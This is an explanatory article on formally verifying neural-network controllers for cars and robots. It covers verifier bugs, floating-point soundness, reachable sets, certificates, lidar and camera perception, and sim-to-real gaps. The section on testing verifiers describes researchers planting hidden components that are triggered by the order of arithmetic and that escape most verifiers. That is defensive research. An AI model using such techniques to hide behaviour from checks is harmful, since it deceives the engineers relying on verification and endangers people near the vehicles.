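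Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. The 2025 competition included 50 properties that were false by design, with counterexamples hidden where ordinary searches would probably miss them. One tool reported 18 of these as true, and another reported 12. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Most of the errors came from a single unfinished tool, whose developer blamed a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. The winning tool also made one error.

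A wrong "true" is much harder to detect than a wrong "false", which anyone can check by running the network on the supposed counterexample. In 2026 a tool called ACT reported all 200 vision-transformer properties as true, 77 more than the winner could prove. No other tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. ACT may have a better method, or it may have a bug that the benchmark can't expose because the benchmark's creators had removed the instances with known counterexamples. ACT had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

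The organisers' long-term solution is to require each tool to produce a proof that a separate checker can verify, as theorem provers already do. Engineers would then have to trust only the checker.

### The size of driving and robot policies

These tools can easily handle small controllers. The adaptive-cruise-control network that Teuber and colleagues trained has four layers of 64 units, about the size of an ACAS Xu network.

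The newer policies that work from camera images are far larger. OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model for robots from 2024, has about 7 billion parameters, and Alpamayo-R1, an open driving model from NVIDIA, has about 10 billion. OpenVLA is about 50 times the size of the largest network in the table and about 90,000 times the size of the vision transformers, which are closer to it in design. Faster tools might narrow this gap, but a verifier that could handle OpenVLA would still need a property to prove, and it is not clear what P should be for a network that receives images.

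### Numbers and the things they stand for

A verifier works with the numbers that enter and leave a network, but engineers care about roads, cars and people. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. In their description, a function e turns a situation in the world into the network's input, the network f calculates an output, and a function u turns the output into an answer or action. The complete solution is u(f(e(situation))), but the verifier analyses only f.

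The gap can cause errors even in a simple controller. Suppose the software divides the distance by 100 before passing it to the braking network, so that 32 m becomes 0.32. An engineer proves that the network brakes for every input between 0.32 and 0.325. If a later version of the software divides by 200 instead, the proof is still valid, but it now covers distances from 64 to 65 m. Engineers could not find the mistake by examining the network or the property. This error is at least easy to fix, because e is a short formula that they can include in the proof.

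Words such as "directly ahead" in the ACAS Xu property are also manageable. Someone has to choose the range of angles that counts as directly ahead, but the angle is one of the network's inputs, and every angle in that range corresponds to a possible position of the other aircraft.

With a camera, e includes the lens, the lighting and everything in view, and nobody has a formula for it. If an engineer wants to prove that the network brakes for pedestrians, P has to pick out the images that show a pedestrian, and nobody has an exact definition of those either. If P includes every possible array of pixels, most inputs are noise that a camera would never produce, and the verifier will find counterexamples that don't matter. If P is too narrow, the proof doesn't cover some real pedestrians.

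The usual compromise is to take images from a dataset and prove that the network's answer stays the same for all small changes to each one. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that this only approximates the set of realistic inputs. Datasets can contain hundreds of millions of items, and in the older standard format the property for a single small image already takes a couple of thousand lines. The changes are also very small, at most 1/255 of each colour value's full range in the vision-transformer benchmark. If a pedestrian takes one step to the left, many pixels change by much more than that, so the proof does not cover the new image.

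Some benchmarks use changes with a physical meaning. MetaRoom tests whether a network that recognises objects in a room gives the same answer when the camera moves or turns slightly. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 instances, but the movements are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre and the turns about 0.00025 degrees. A robot's camera moves further than that when the robot vibrates. Another benchmark uses a second network to generate distorted versions of handwritten digits, and several tools settled all 72 of its instances. The proof covers the distortions that the second network can generate, which may not match real ones.

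Engineers can assume a bound on the error in a camera-based distance estimate and prove the rest of the system safe under that assumption, without defining "pedestrian". The assumed bound needs its own evidence.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Even when P and Q are right, the function in the proof may differ from the program in the car. Most verifiers model a network as a function of real numbers. But the program uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so it rounds after almost every operation.

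Rounding makes the order of addition matter. In double precision, the common 64-bit format, whole numbers are exact up to 2⁵³, but the next number the format can represent is 2⁵³ + 2. Adding 1 to 2⁵³ therefore gives 2⁵³ again, under the usual rounding rule. As a result,

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

The correct answer is 1. Single precision, a 32-bit format that many networks use, has the same problem at 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

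A neuron adds up many numbers, and because the computer rounds as it goes, the total can depend on the order of addition. That order depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the computer handles at once. On parallel hardware, it can also change from one run to the next. Two computers with identical copies of a network may therefore produce different outputs from the same image.

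In 2020 Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed how to exploit floating-point errors to find inputs that violated properties a verifier had reported as true. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity write in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) that this attack requires the verifier and the deployed network to use different precision, and they set out to show that the problem is more general.

Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the network's exact, real-number output, and practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed program could produce. Many verifiers round their own bounds outwards, which makes them theoretically sound, but Szász and colleagues proved that this does not guarantee practical soundness.

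Their argument needs only a sum of fixed numbers, which is the simplest thing a neuron can calculate. Suppose a verifier uses interval arithmetic and adds the numbers in the order (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1. Every step is exact, so its lower and upper bounds are both 1. But a computer that calculates (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ gets 0, which is outside those bounds. If the verifier had used this second order, it would have rounded 2⁵³ + 1 down to 2⁵³ and up to 2⁵³ + 2, giving bounds of 0 and 2, which contain both results.

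The general theorem is that whenever a computer may add numbers in any order, interval arithmetic misses a possible result for some numbers and some order. It holds for every fixed rounding rule in the floating-point standard. The verifier's lower bound is reliable if it uses the order that gives the lowest computed result, and its upper bound is reliable if it uses the order that gives the highest. But sorting the numbers from largest to smallest does not always give the lowest result, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard. More advanced methods, including the linear bounds in the CROWN family, have the same weakness.

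### Testing verifiers with planted behaviour

To test real tools, Szász and colleagues took a network that recognises handwritten digits and planted hidden components in several copies of it. Each component had no effect under some kinds of arithmetic, but under others it reduced the network's accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%.

One type of component responded to the precision of the arithmetic, and three responded to the order of addition. The researchers ran the three order-based versions in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, ordinary and graphics processors, and batches of one or ten images. On a graphics processor, changing only the batch size from one to ten raised one version's accuracy from 0.11% to 98.11%.

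They then gave the networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations, including MIPVerify, DeepPoly and earlier members of the CROWN family. A verifier passed if it did not report the network as robust on any of 100 test images.

| What activates the planted behaviour | Environments where it appeared | Configurations that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | whichever precision it targeted | 0 of 10 |
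| Order of addition, easiest to detect | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on the harder version to luck, since their theorem shows that the methods offer no guarantee.

The experiment shows that someone who can alter a network before verification, such as a dishonest supplier, can hide behaviour from the verifier, but not that ordinary networks contain anything similar. The hardest version never misbehaved in any of the environments tested. In a network without planted components, rounding usually changes the output only slightly, which matters when the output is very close to the limit in Q. If the total rounding error is known to be below 0.01 m/s², an engineer can allow for it by proving that the braking network always outputs −6.01 m/s² or lower when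 the rule requires −6.

Such differences do occur without an attacker. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another. When they allowed for an error of one millionth in checking counterexamples, 19 properties that one tool had reported as true on CIFAR-100 counted as false.

For 2026, the organisers required the input of a counterexample to satisfy P exactly but allowed its output to fall short of violating Q by up to 0.0001. A tool that submits such a borderline counterexample receives full points, but a tool that reported the property as true isn't penalised for it. This seems to have mattered in a benchmark on adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN reported 34 of the benchmark's 50 properties as true, while two other tools reported 17 as false. These add up to 51, so the tools must have disagreed about at least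 one property, yet none of them lost points.

### Possible remedies

The most direct remedy is to make the deployed computer always use the same precision, rounding rule and order of addition. A verifier that follows exactly the same steps is then practically sound. Szász and colleagues expect that practical verifiers will need strong assumptions of this sort. However, engineers must know every relevant detail of the car's hardware and software, and a new library or processor may invalidate the proof.

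Fixed-point arithmetic stores every number as a whole multiple of a fixed step, such as 1/1,024. Adding these numbers is the same as adding whole numbers, so the order doesn't affect the result as long as the total fits the format. Multiplication still needs rounding, but the error has a known limit. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a promising way to achieve soundness in practice, though they did not test it. Its smaller range of values can reduce a network's accuracy, so engineers would have to convert the network before verifying it.

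Another option is to verify the program that runs in the car instead of an idealised description of the network. That description is often vague. Most verifiers read networks in a format called ONNX, and Cordeiro and colleagues note that its documentation describes convolution, one of the main operations in image networks, in one sentence, without defining it mathematically. A working group is preparing a stricter version of the format for safety-related systems. Claude's proofs about open-source libraries already cover compiled programs, but they show that a program doesn't crash, which is a much simpler kind of property than a bound on a network's output. Those programs are also single-threaded, so their operations run in a fixed order, whereas large networks normally run on parallel hardware, where the order can vary.

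Properties also need a precise language. The first version of VNN-LIB, the competition's format for properties, had no formally defined syntax, so tools sometimes accepted files that others rejected. It also could not express some useful properties. For example, checking that braking never becomes weaker when the obstacle is closer requires comparing two runs of the same network. Researchers sometimes got around such limits by adding layers to the network that calculated whether the property was true, then verifying the enlarged network.

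VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and strict types, and it supports nonlinear conditions and properties that involve several networks or several runs of one network. An engineer could use it to write the curved braking threshold directly instead of covering the region with boxes. Ladner and colleagues report that every regular benchmark in the 2026 competition came with a version in the new format, although some tools had to fall back on the old format for features they did not support. Four additional benchmarks were available only in VNN-LIB 2.0, and only two to five of the 13 tools settled any instances on each. All 50 properties in one of these benchmarks, which tests monotonicity in the ACAS Xu networks, were false.

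## From a verified model to a physical vehicle

A proof about the network alone covers one decision at a time. For the braking car this is enough, because the braking rule links each decision to the safety of the whole trip. Most tasks have no such rule. A network that steers a car round a corner can turn slightly too early or too late at one moment and still get round safely, so whether a steering angle is acceptable depends on the angles that follow it. Engineers therefore combine the network π with the vehicle model f into a single function that gives the next state from the present one:

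g(x) = f(x, π(x))

They can then calculate every state the vehicle could get into, or look for a certificate that rules out the unsafe ones.

### Reachable sets

A reachable set contains all the states a system can get into from given starting states. A typical tool calculates it like this:

1. It starts with a box that contains every permitted starting state, such as all positions within 1 m of the lane centre and all speeds from 19 to 20 m/s.
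2. It calculates bounds on the network's output over the whole box, using the same methods as a network verifier.
3. It passes the box and those bounds through the vehicle model. The result is a new box that contains every state the vehicle could be in one step later.
4. It checks whether the new box overlaps the unsafe set.
5. If there is no overlap, it returns to step 2 with the new box.

If the tool reaches the last step without finding an overlap, the modelled vehicle is safe for that many steps. An overlap is inconclusive, because the box may contain states the vehicle can't reach.

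A vehicle also moves between decisions. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, Shen and Chou (2026) model this motion by holding the network's output constant until the next decision and following the equations of motion in much smaller steps. They describe the set of possible states with a simple polynomial plus an interval wide enough to cover the polynomial's error.

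### Why the error grows

The boxes are usually larger than the true reachable sets. Each cycle starts from the previous box, so the excess can build up.

Some of the excess comes from lost correlations. Suppose a car starts within 1 m of the lane centre and its controller removes half of the offset in each cycle. If x is the offset and u is the correction, then u = −x/2 and the next offset is x + u = x/2. After ten cycles, the car is within a millimetre of the centre. But a tool that stores only a separate range for each variable records x as between −1 and 1 and u as between −0.5 and 0.5, so it calculates a next offset between −1.5 and 1.5. Those ranges allow a car 1 m to the left to steer further left. After ten cycles, the calculated range extends 58 m to either side of the lane centre.

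Linear bounds on u as a function of x prevent this. If the bounds guarantee that u is within 1 cm of −x/2, the next offset is within 1 cm of x/2, and the total excess never grows beyond 2 cm.

The shape of the box causes a different error, called wrapping. Suppose the true set is a square with sides of 1 m that turns by 45 degrees in each step without growing. The smallest upright box around the turned square has sides of 1.41 m. In the next step, the tool turns that box and draws a larger one around it. After ten steps, the box has sides of 32 m, although the true set still has sides of 1 m.

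Splitting the starting box into smaller boxes and following each one separately reduces both errors. But the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of state variables. Halving the range of each of 12 variables gives 4,096 boxes, and dividing each range into ten gives a trillion.

Verifiers often describe a vehicle as a hybrid system, which combines continuous motion with sudden switches. No algorithm can decide for every hybrid system whether it can reach an unsafe state, so tools can't avoid approximation altogether. Manganaris and colleagues note that early methods for learned policies often had large over-approximation errors. Many of these methods joined a network verifier to an existing tool for equations of motion. Tran and Xiang (2020) explain in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* that Verisig instead rewrites the network as a hybrid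 system, so that one tool can analyse the network and the vehicle together. This works for networks with smooth activation functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, but not for those with ReLU.

A tool can also work backwards from the unsafe set and calculate which states could lead into it. If none of them is a permitted starting state, the system is safe. Backward analysis is harder because it has to run the network in reverse, but *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) found that combining it with forward analysis improved performance.

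### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

Reachable sets normally cover a limited time, but a certificate can cover unlimited time because its condition is checked on a single step, like the invariant in the braking proof.

The certificate for safety is a barrier function h, which must satisfy three conditions:

- h(x) ≥ 0 for every permitted starting state.
- h(x) < 0 for every unsafe state.
- If h(x) ≥ 0, then h(g(x)) ≥ 0.

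The system starts with h at zero or above, and no step can take h below zero, so the system never enters an unsafe state. For the braking car, h can be the spare room. If the network lets the car coast for one cycle at 20 m/s, 34 m from the obstacle, h falls from 0.67 m to −1.33 m. This violates the third condition, and a verifier would report the state as a counterexample.

A Lyapunov function V proves that a system settles at a target state x*, such as the lane centre. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give its conditions for a region around the target:

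- V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 everywhere else in the region.
- V(g(x)) < V(x) for every x in the region other than x*.

For the car that halves its offset in each cycle, V(x) = x² works, because V(g(x)) = x²/4. The proof also has to show that the state never leaves the region.

To check such a condition, the verifier α,β-CROWN treats the network, the vehicle model and the certificate as one large function and applies branch and bound to it, as it does to a network alone. It can process tens of thousands of the resulting pieces at once on a graphics processor. It needs a small tolerance near the target, where V(g(x)) and V(x) are both almost zero. In one example, Li, Zhong and colleagues require V to fall by at least 10% in each step, with a tolerance of one millionth. This proves that V gets down to about 0.00001, but not that the system settles exactly at the target.

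Each check covers only one step, so errors do not build up over time. But a suitable function is hard to find, and failing to find one does not show that the system is unsafe. The verifier also has to cover the whole region, which becomes harder with every extra state variable.

### What the tools could verify in 2026

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, compared their new tool, CLIPPER, with five others on 12 benchmarks from a 2025 competition. These are some of the run times for CLIPPER and for CORA, the strongest of the other tools:

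| Benchmark | State variables | Hidden layers of the network | Steps | CLIPPER | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 of 20 units | 50 | 0.5 s | 60.4 s |
| Car model driving to a goal | 4 | 1 of 500 | 50 | 79.1 s | 13.3 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard network | 4 | 2 of 64 | 30 | 865.1 s | 265.1 s |
| Same robot, network trained for robustness | 4 | 2 of 64 | 30 | 105.5 s | 7.4 s |
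| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 3 of 64 | 30 | 3.5 s | inconclusive |
| Aeroplane | 12 | 100, 100 and 20 | 20 | 14.6 s | inconclusive |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | 40 | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 of 64 | 50 | inconclusive | inconclusive |

The aeroplane benchmark's specification is false, so its time is for computing the reachable sets, not for a proof. CLIPPER proved six of the eight benchmarks with true specifications. On the car model, it took 79 seconds, while OVERTVerify, a tool from 2022, took four and a half hours. CORA was even faster, probably because it can use tilted shapes, which reduce wrapping when the car turns.

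These problems are small. No network in the suite has more than 512 hidden units, and all of them receive exact state variables instead of sensor data. The proof for cruise control covers five seconds in which the car ahead starts 79 to 100 m away and brakes. The proof applies to an approximation of the motion in steps of 0.1 seconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 3 m.

The vehicle's equations seem to cause more of the difficulty than the network. CLIPPER can split either the vehicle's states or the network's neurons, whichever is likely to bring the larger improvement, but it never split a neuron in these benchmarks. For the car model, only seven of the 500 neurons could be either on or off within the first sets it calculated.

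Akinwande and colleagues also applied CLIPPER to an emergency-braking system in which a second network imitated the camera. Earlier researchers had divided its distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and could neither prove nor refute safety in 3,868 of them. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of those, but 1,105 needed no analysis of the network, because the car would slow down and stop in time even if the controller never braked.

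Other tools can handle more state variables. Shen and Chou calculated reachable sets for a model of six drones with 72 state variables, over 100 steps, in about 0.2 seconds. The calculated position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 sampled runs. But those steps cover only two seconds of flight, and the method did much worse over longer periods. For a single drone controlled by a neural network, the calculated sets typically had 1.9 times the volume of the sampled ones over the original period and 18.6 times the volume over a period five times as long. Those ratios leave out the 42% of cases in which the calculated set became infinitely large. Splitting the starting set reduced that share to 24% and the 18.6 ratio to 6.2.

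Some of Shen and Chou's vehicle models are neural networks trained on recorded motion. As they acknowledge, the guarantees then apply to the learned model, and an engineer would have to add a measured bound on the model's error to extend them to the physical vehicle.

### The racing-car study

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) used a one-tenth-scale racing car to test how much engineers can learn about a real vehicle from a closed-loop proof. The car drove at up to about 2.4 m/s along corridors with right-angled turns, steered by a network that used only lidar measurements.

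They modelled the car with four state variables: two for position, one for speed and one for heading. For each lidar ray, the model uses geometry to calculate which wall the ray hits and returns the distance to that wall, up to 5 m. They then trained the networks in simulation with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3. The reward was 10 for each safe step and −100 for a crash, with a small penalty for sharp steering on the straights.

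The property was that a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm range in the middle of the corridor would stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds. Seven seconds is long enough for the car to take the first turn and get about halfway down the next corridor. Verisig divided the starting range into slices of 0.5 cm or less and analysed each one separately.

A full lidar scan has 1,081 rays, far more than Verisig could handle. When the car's position is uncertain, a ray near a corner might hit either of two walls, and the tool has to follow both cases. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of rays. Ivanov and colleagues therefore used 21, 41 or 61 rays:

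- **21 rays.** They trained 12 controllers, and Verisig verified seven. It ran out of time on four and crashed on the other. A slice took between one and two and a half hours on average for the verified controllers, with only about a tenth of that time spent on the network.
- **41 rays.** Verisig handled one of two controllers, except for two of its 100 slices, which did not finish within 24 hours.
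- **61 rays.** It verified neither of two controllers.

Ivanov and colleagues then ran all twelve 21-ray controllers on the real car, in a corridor with the same dimensions as the modelled one. Each controller drove ten times with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten times with them uncovered. They counted a run as safe if the car didn't hit a wall, which is weaker than the 0.3 m clearance required in the proof.

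Of the 120 runs with the surfaces covered, 109 were safe, compared with only 76 when the surfaces were uncovered. In the uncovered corridor, two verified controllers had 0 and 2 safe runs out of 10, while one that Verisig could not verify had 8.

The false assumption was that every lidar ray returns the distance to the wall it hits. When a shiny surface reflects the ray away, the sensor receives nothing back and registers no obstacle in that direction. The controller may then steer towards the apparent gap in the wall. Covering the shiny surfaces did not remove this problem completely, so even the verified controllers crashed in 6 of their 70 runs with the surfaces covered.

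In the covered corridor, the verified controllers tested by Ivanov and colleagues were safe in 64 of 70 runs (91%) and the unverified ones in 45 of 50 (90%). This is good evidence that the lidar model is fairly accurate without reflections. Ivanov and colleagues also conclude that the verification result in this corridor is "strongly correlated with safe performance", but the two rates do not show that a verified controller was a better choice than an unverified one.

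In the uncovered corridor, the verified controllers did look better, with 47 safe runs out of 70 (67%) against 29 out of 50 (58%). But this difference disappears when the controllers are separated by training algorithm:

| Training algorithm | Verified | Controllers | Safe runs, covered | Safe runs, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | yes | 5 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| TD3 | no | 1 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
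| DDPG | yes | 2 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| DDPG | no | 4 | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |

The TD3 controllers were safe in 90% of uncovered runs whether or not Verisig had verified them. Among the DDPG controllers, the verified ones did worse. The verified group looked better overall because it contained five of the six TD3 controllers. There are too few controllers to conclude that verification is useless or harmful, but the table contains no evidence that a proof based on perfect lidar protected the car from imperfect lidar.

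The difficulty of the proof may have been more informative than its result. Verisig verified the five TD3 controllers with slices of 0.5 cm but needed slices of 0.2 cm for the two DDPG controllers. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that a network that needs smaller slices may be more sensitive to input errors. The crashes are consistent with this, although the study can't separate the effect of sensitivity from other effects of the training algorithm.

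The researchers reproduced the crashes in simulation by removing five rays near the turn. With those rays removed, four controllers that had completed 0, 4, 9 and 9 safe runs in the uncovered corridor were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs. But the researchers could not train a controller that coped with the missing rays.

### A learned model of lidar noise

Waite, Robey and colleagues tried to replace the false assumption with a more realistic one in a follow-up, *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023). They kept the geometric lidar model and added a network that predicts, from the car's position and heading, which of the 21 rays will be lost. The combined model sets each lost ray to the maximum range, as the real sensor does. They trained this network on 115 runs from the earlier study, after estimating the car's position in each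 because nobody had recorded it. They also trained a "denoiser", a small network meant to restore the clean scan before it reaches the controller.

Waite and colleagues then verified one of the TD3 controllers, together with the denoiser and the noise model. They proved that, in the model, a car starting within the same 20 cm range gets safely round the turn even with the predicted reflections. The proof took 8,236 checks of about three hours each, or nearly three years of computing time, which they spread over many processors.

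This proof is better than the original because it includes the fault that caused the crashes. It now assumes that the noise network predicts every harmful reflection, and the evidence for that is weak. Waite and colleagues used all 115 runs for training, leaving none for a separate test. The version of the noise network in the proof reproduced 87% of the scans exactly. On some of the others, the controller's steering differed from its response to the real scan by as much as 30 degrees, its full range. One controller had crashed in all ten uncovered runs, but 29% of its simulations with the noise model were safe. The team also did not run the controller with its denoiser on the real car, so nobody knows whether it would crash less often.

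A different corridor would have different reflections, so it would need new data and another proof. Fixing one error may not be enough, because the 2025 review *The Reality Gap in Robotics* describes the difference between simulation and reality as many smaller gaps, each from a physical effect that the simulator models incorrectly.

### From simulation to a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) measured the difference between simulation and reality for a full-sized car. They used a formal specification to search a simulator for dangerous situations rather than to prove the car safe, then repeated some of those situations on a test track in California.

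The car was a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system that detects obstacles with neural networks. It had to turn right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed the road, stopped partway and then continued. Three numbers varied: when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before stopping, and how long they waited. The specification was

□(distance > 2.5 m)

with the distance measured from the centre of the car to the centre of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 m from the car's centre, so 2.5 m leaves little room.

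About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests violated the specification. Fremont and colleagues chose seven tests for the track: two that had been unsafe in simulation, three that were safe but close to unsafe ones, and two that were comfortably safe. A dummy on a motorised platform served as the pedestrian. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day to complete about 25 runs.

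The car violated the specification in five of the eight track runs (62.5%) of the two unsafe tests, and in one of those five it hit the dummy. It was safe in 14 of the 15 track runs (93.3%) of the five safe tests. The simulator was therefore useful for finding dangerous tests, since a random choice of tests would have included few failures.

Simulation was less reliable as evidence of safety. Of 15 runs of tests that were safe in simulation, 14 were safe and one was an unsafe near miss, with a minimum distance of 1.94 m compared with 5.85 m in the simulator. Results also varied widely between runs of the same test, and in one case the minimum distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m. Even if the runs are treated as independent, 14 safe runs out of 15 are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from below 1% to about 32%.

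To measure the gap more precisely, Fremont and colleagues took four track runs and simulated each again with the timings from the track. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which is based on the largest difference in position or timing between two runs. The distance is 1 if two runs match except for a 1 m difference at a single point, or a one-second delay throughout. A known upper limit on this distance would let engineers carry a temporal-logic guarantee from the simulator to the car, provided the simulated run met the requirement by a large enough margin.

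The average distances between real and simulated runs were 5.1 to 10.9, so even the smallest was more than twice the 2.5 m in the specification. Repeated simulations of the same run also differed, by 1.1 to 3.7. Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car. The real car turned less sharply than the simulated one, possibly because it was driving slightly uphill.

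The failures on the track had several causes. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk round the car. In the other four unsafe runs, its planner switched back and forth between giving way and going ahead.

### Putting a bound on the gap

Newer methods try to measure the difference between simulation and reality and include it in the guarantee. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) does this for each step of the motion. It uses data to calculate a bound γ(x, u) on the difference between the average next state and the model's prediction f(x, u). The bound holds with a stated probability for every state x and action u in a given range.

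An engineer could add this bound to every step of a reachable-set calculation, which would make the boxes larger but bring the result closer to the real machine. The bound covers only the average next state, so random variation around that average needs a separate allowance. Extending the bound from the sampled states to the rest also requires a limit on how quickly behaviour can change between neighbouring states. In the racing-car study, a small change in the car's position could make a lidar ray disappear, so a bound that relies on smooth change would not suit the sensor.

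Other methods skip the individual steps and estimate how well the machine performs overall. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine many simulated trials with a few real ones. They pair each real trial with a simulation of the same situation, such as the same object in the same starting position. With Y for a real score and F for a simulated one, the simplest version of their estimate is

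average of F over many extra simulations + average of (Y − F) over the pairs

Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of 1,000 extra simulations. In 50 paired trials, it succeeds 41 times in simulation and 36 times in reality. The real success rate in these trials is 10 percentage points lower (5/50), so the method subtracts 10 points from 80% and estimates a real success rate of 70%. It also gives a confidence interval that is valid even if the simulator is poor.

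The quality of the simulator affects only the width of the interval. According to *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026), the ideal simulator for this method has the same error in every trial, even if it is inaccurate. If it always gives a score 0.1 too high, a few pairs are enough to correct it. In experiments with robot arms, Badithela and colleagues needed 20–25% fewer real trials to get equally tight bounds. They also describe a case where the gap was so large that simulation didn't help.

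The method assumes that the trials are independent samples from the range of situations the claim covers. Trials in a laboratory with 20 objects therefore support a claim about that laboratory and similar objects, but not about a stranger's kitchen. The result also bounds only average performance, so a real success rate of at least 95% still allows one failure in 20.

Matched pairs can be hard to obtain, and *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* notes that sometimes no reliable match exists. A red box is easy to put in the same place in a laboratory and in a simulator, but traffic probably has no reliable match, because the simulation would have to reproduce how every driver and pedestrian behaved. Even with one car and one dummy on an empty track, Fremont and colleagues had to move the car slightly in the simulator because Apollo would not drive from the recorded starting position.

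Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, address how to decide, after simulation, whether a newly trained policy should replace the current one on the real machine. Their method, Dejavu, keeps a sequence of such replacements safe with a stated probability, however many there are. A bad simulator doesn't weaken this guarantee, but the method then needs more real-world data. They tested it on three benchmarks with deliberately misconfigured simulators.

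Dejavu requires a baseline policy that already operates safely in the real environment. A company with a working warehouse robot has such a policy and could use Dejavu to replace it with a better one, but a company about to put its first driverless car on the road could not, because it has no baseline.

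## Proofs that depend on learned perception

A proof about a vehicle that steers by lidar can use geometry to model the sensor's readings, although reflections made that model inaccurate in the racing-car study. Camera images usually can't be modelled this way, because photographs from the same spot differ with the sun, the rain and the age of the road markings.

Equations for the camera image exist for very simple scenes. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that calculates the image a pinhole camera would record in an artificial world built from triangles. The largest road scenes had about 800 triangle edges, and each took about an hour to analyse. A real street would need far more triangles, as well as a model of light and weather.

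Researchers therefore replace the camera in the proof with a simpler model, and often replace the perception network as well. The guarantee applies to the real vehicle only if the model covers the behaviour of the real camera and network. Engineers who use these methods have to write down an assumption about perception, which published guarantees seldom include.

A common test case is TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a photograph to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle in degrees between its heading and the line. A controller uses these two estimates to steer.

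### Perception contracts

A perception contract is a stated bound on the error of a learned perception component, strong enough for the rest of the system to be proved safe. For each true state x, it gives a set M(x) of acceptable estimates. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it by two conditions:

- **Conformance.** In every state x that satisfies the invariant, and in every environment within a stated range, the network's estimate is in M(x).
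- **Correctness.** If the controller receives any estimate in M(x), the next state still satisfies the invariant.

Engineers can prove correctness because it involves only the controller and the vehicle model, but they can only test conformance, which is an assumption about the camera, the network and the weather. Mitra and colleagues explain that a network verifier doesn't help prove conformance, because the contract compares the estimate with the true state, which is not one of the network's inputs.

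Suppose the braking car gets its distance from a camera, and the estimate may be up to 10% too high. At 20 m/s, the car may accelerate only if the obstacle is at least 36.0 m away. But a reported distance of 36.0 m could mean a true distance of 32.7 m, and the car needs 33.3 m to stop. Raising the threshold on the reported distance to 1.1 × 36.0, or about 39.6 m, fixes this. The true distance is then at least 36.0 m whenever the car accelerates, so the original proof applies.

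The higher threshold makes the car less useful. With an exact estimate, it brakes 3.6 m sooner than necessary. If the estimate is 10% too low, it brakes at a true distance of 44 m.

The 10% bound is also stricter than safety requires. At 20 m/s, a car that satisfies the invariant is at least 33.3 m from the obstacle, and it can safely accelerate beyond 36.0 m. An overestimate can therefore cause harm only when the true distance is between those two values and the estimate reaches 39.6 m. At 100 m, an estimate of twice the true distance would not make the car's next decision unsafe, so a contract can allow large errors where they are harmless. But no percentage bound covers an obstacle that the network misses completely, because the car then acts as though the road were clear.

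Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, showed how to calculate a contract from the safety requirement. Their main example was a simulated electric car that stayed in its lane using LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings. They divided the car's possible positions and headings into as many as 160 cells and treated each cell as follows:

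1. They collected at least 300 simulated images and fitted a linear formula to LaneNet's estimates, which captured any consistent bias.
2. They searched for the estimate closest to the formula's prediction that would make the car break the invariant.
3. They set the contract's radius just below that distance.

Any estimate inside the radius is therefore safe. They confirmed this by putting the contract into C code for the controller and the car and checking the code with a program-analysis tool.

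Hsieh and colleagues then measured how often LaneNet's estimates fell inside the radius. With the smallest cells, the share was above 90% in several of them. It was very low in states where the steering error was close to zero, such as when the car was in the middle of the lane and pointing straight ahead. The invariant required the steering error never to grow, so it left almost no room for a wrong estimate in those states. They consider this less of a problem because a centred car is in little danger. That is plausible, but a car that drives well spends most of its time in those states, and the proof does not cover them.

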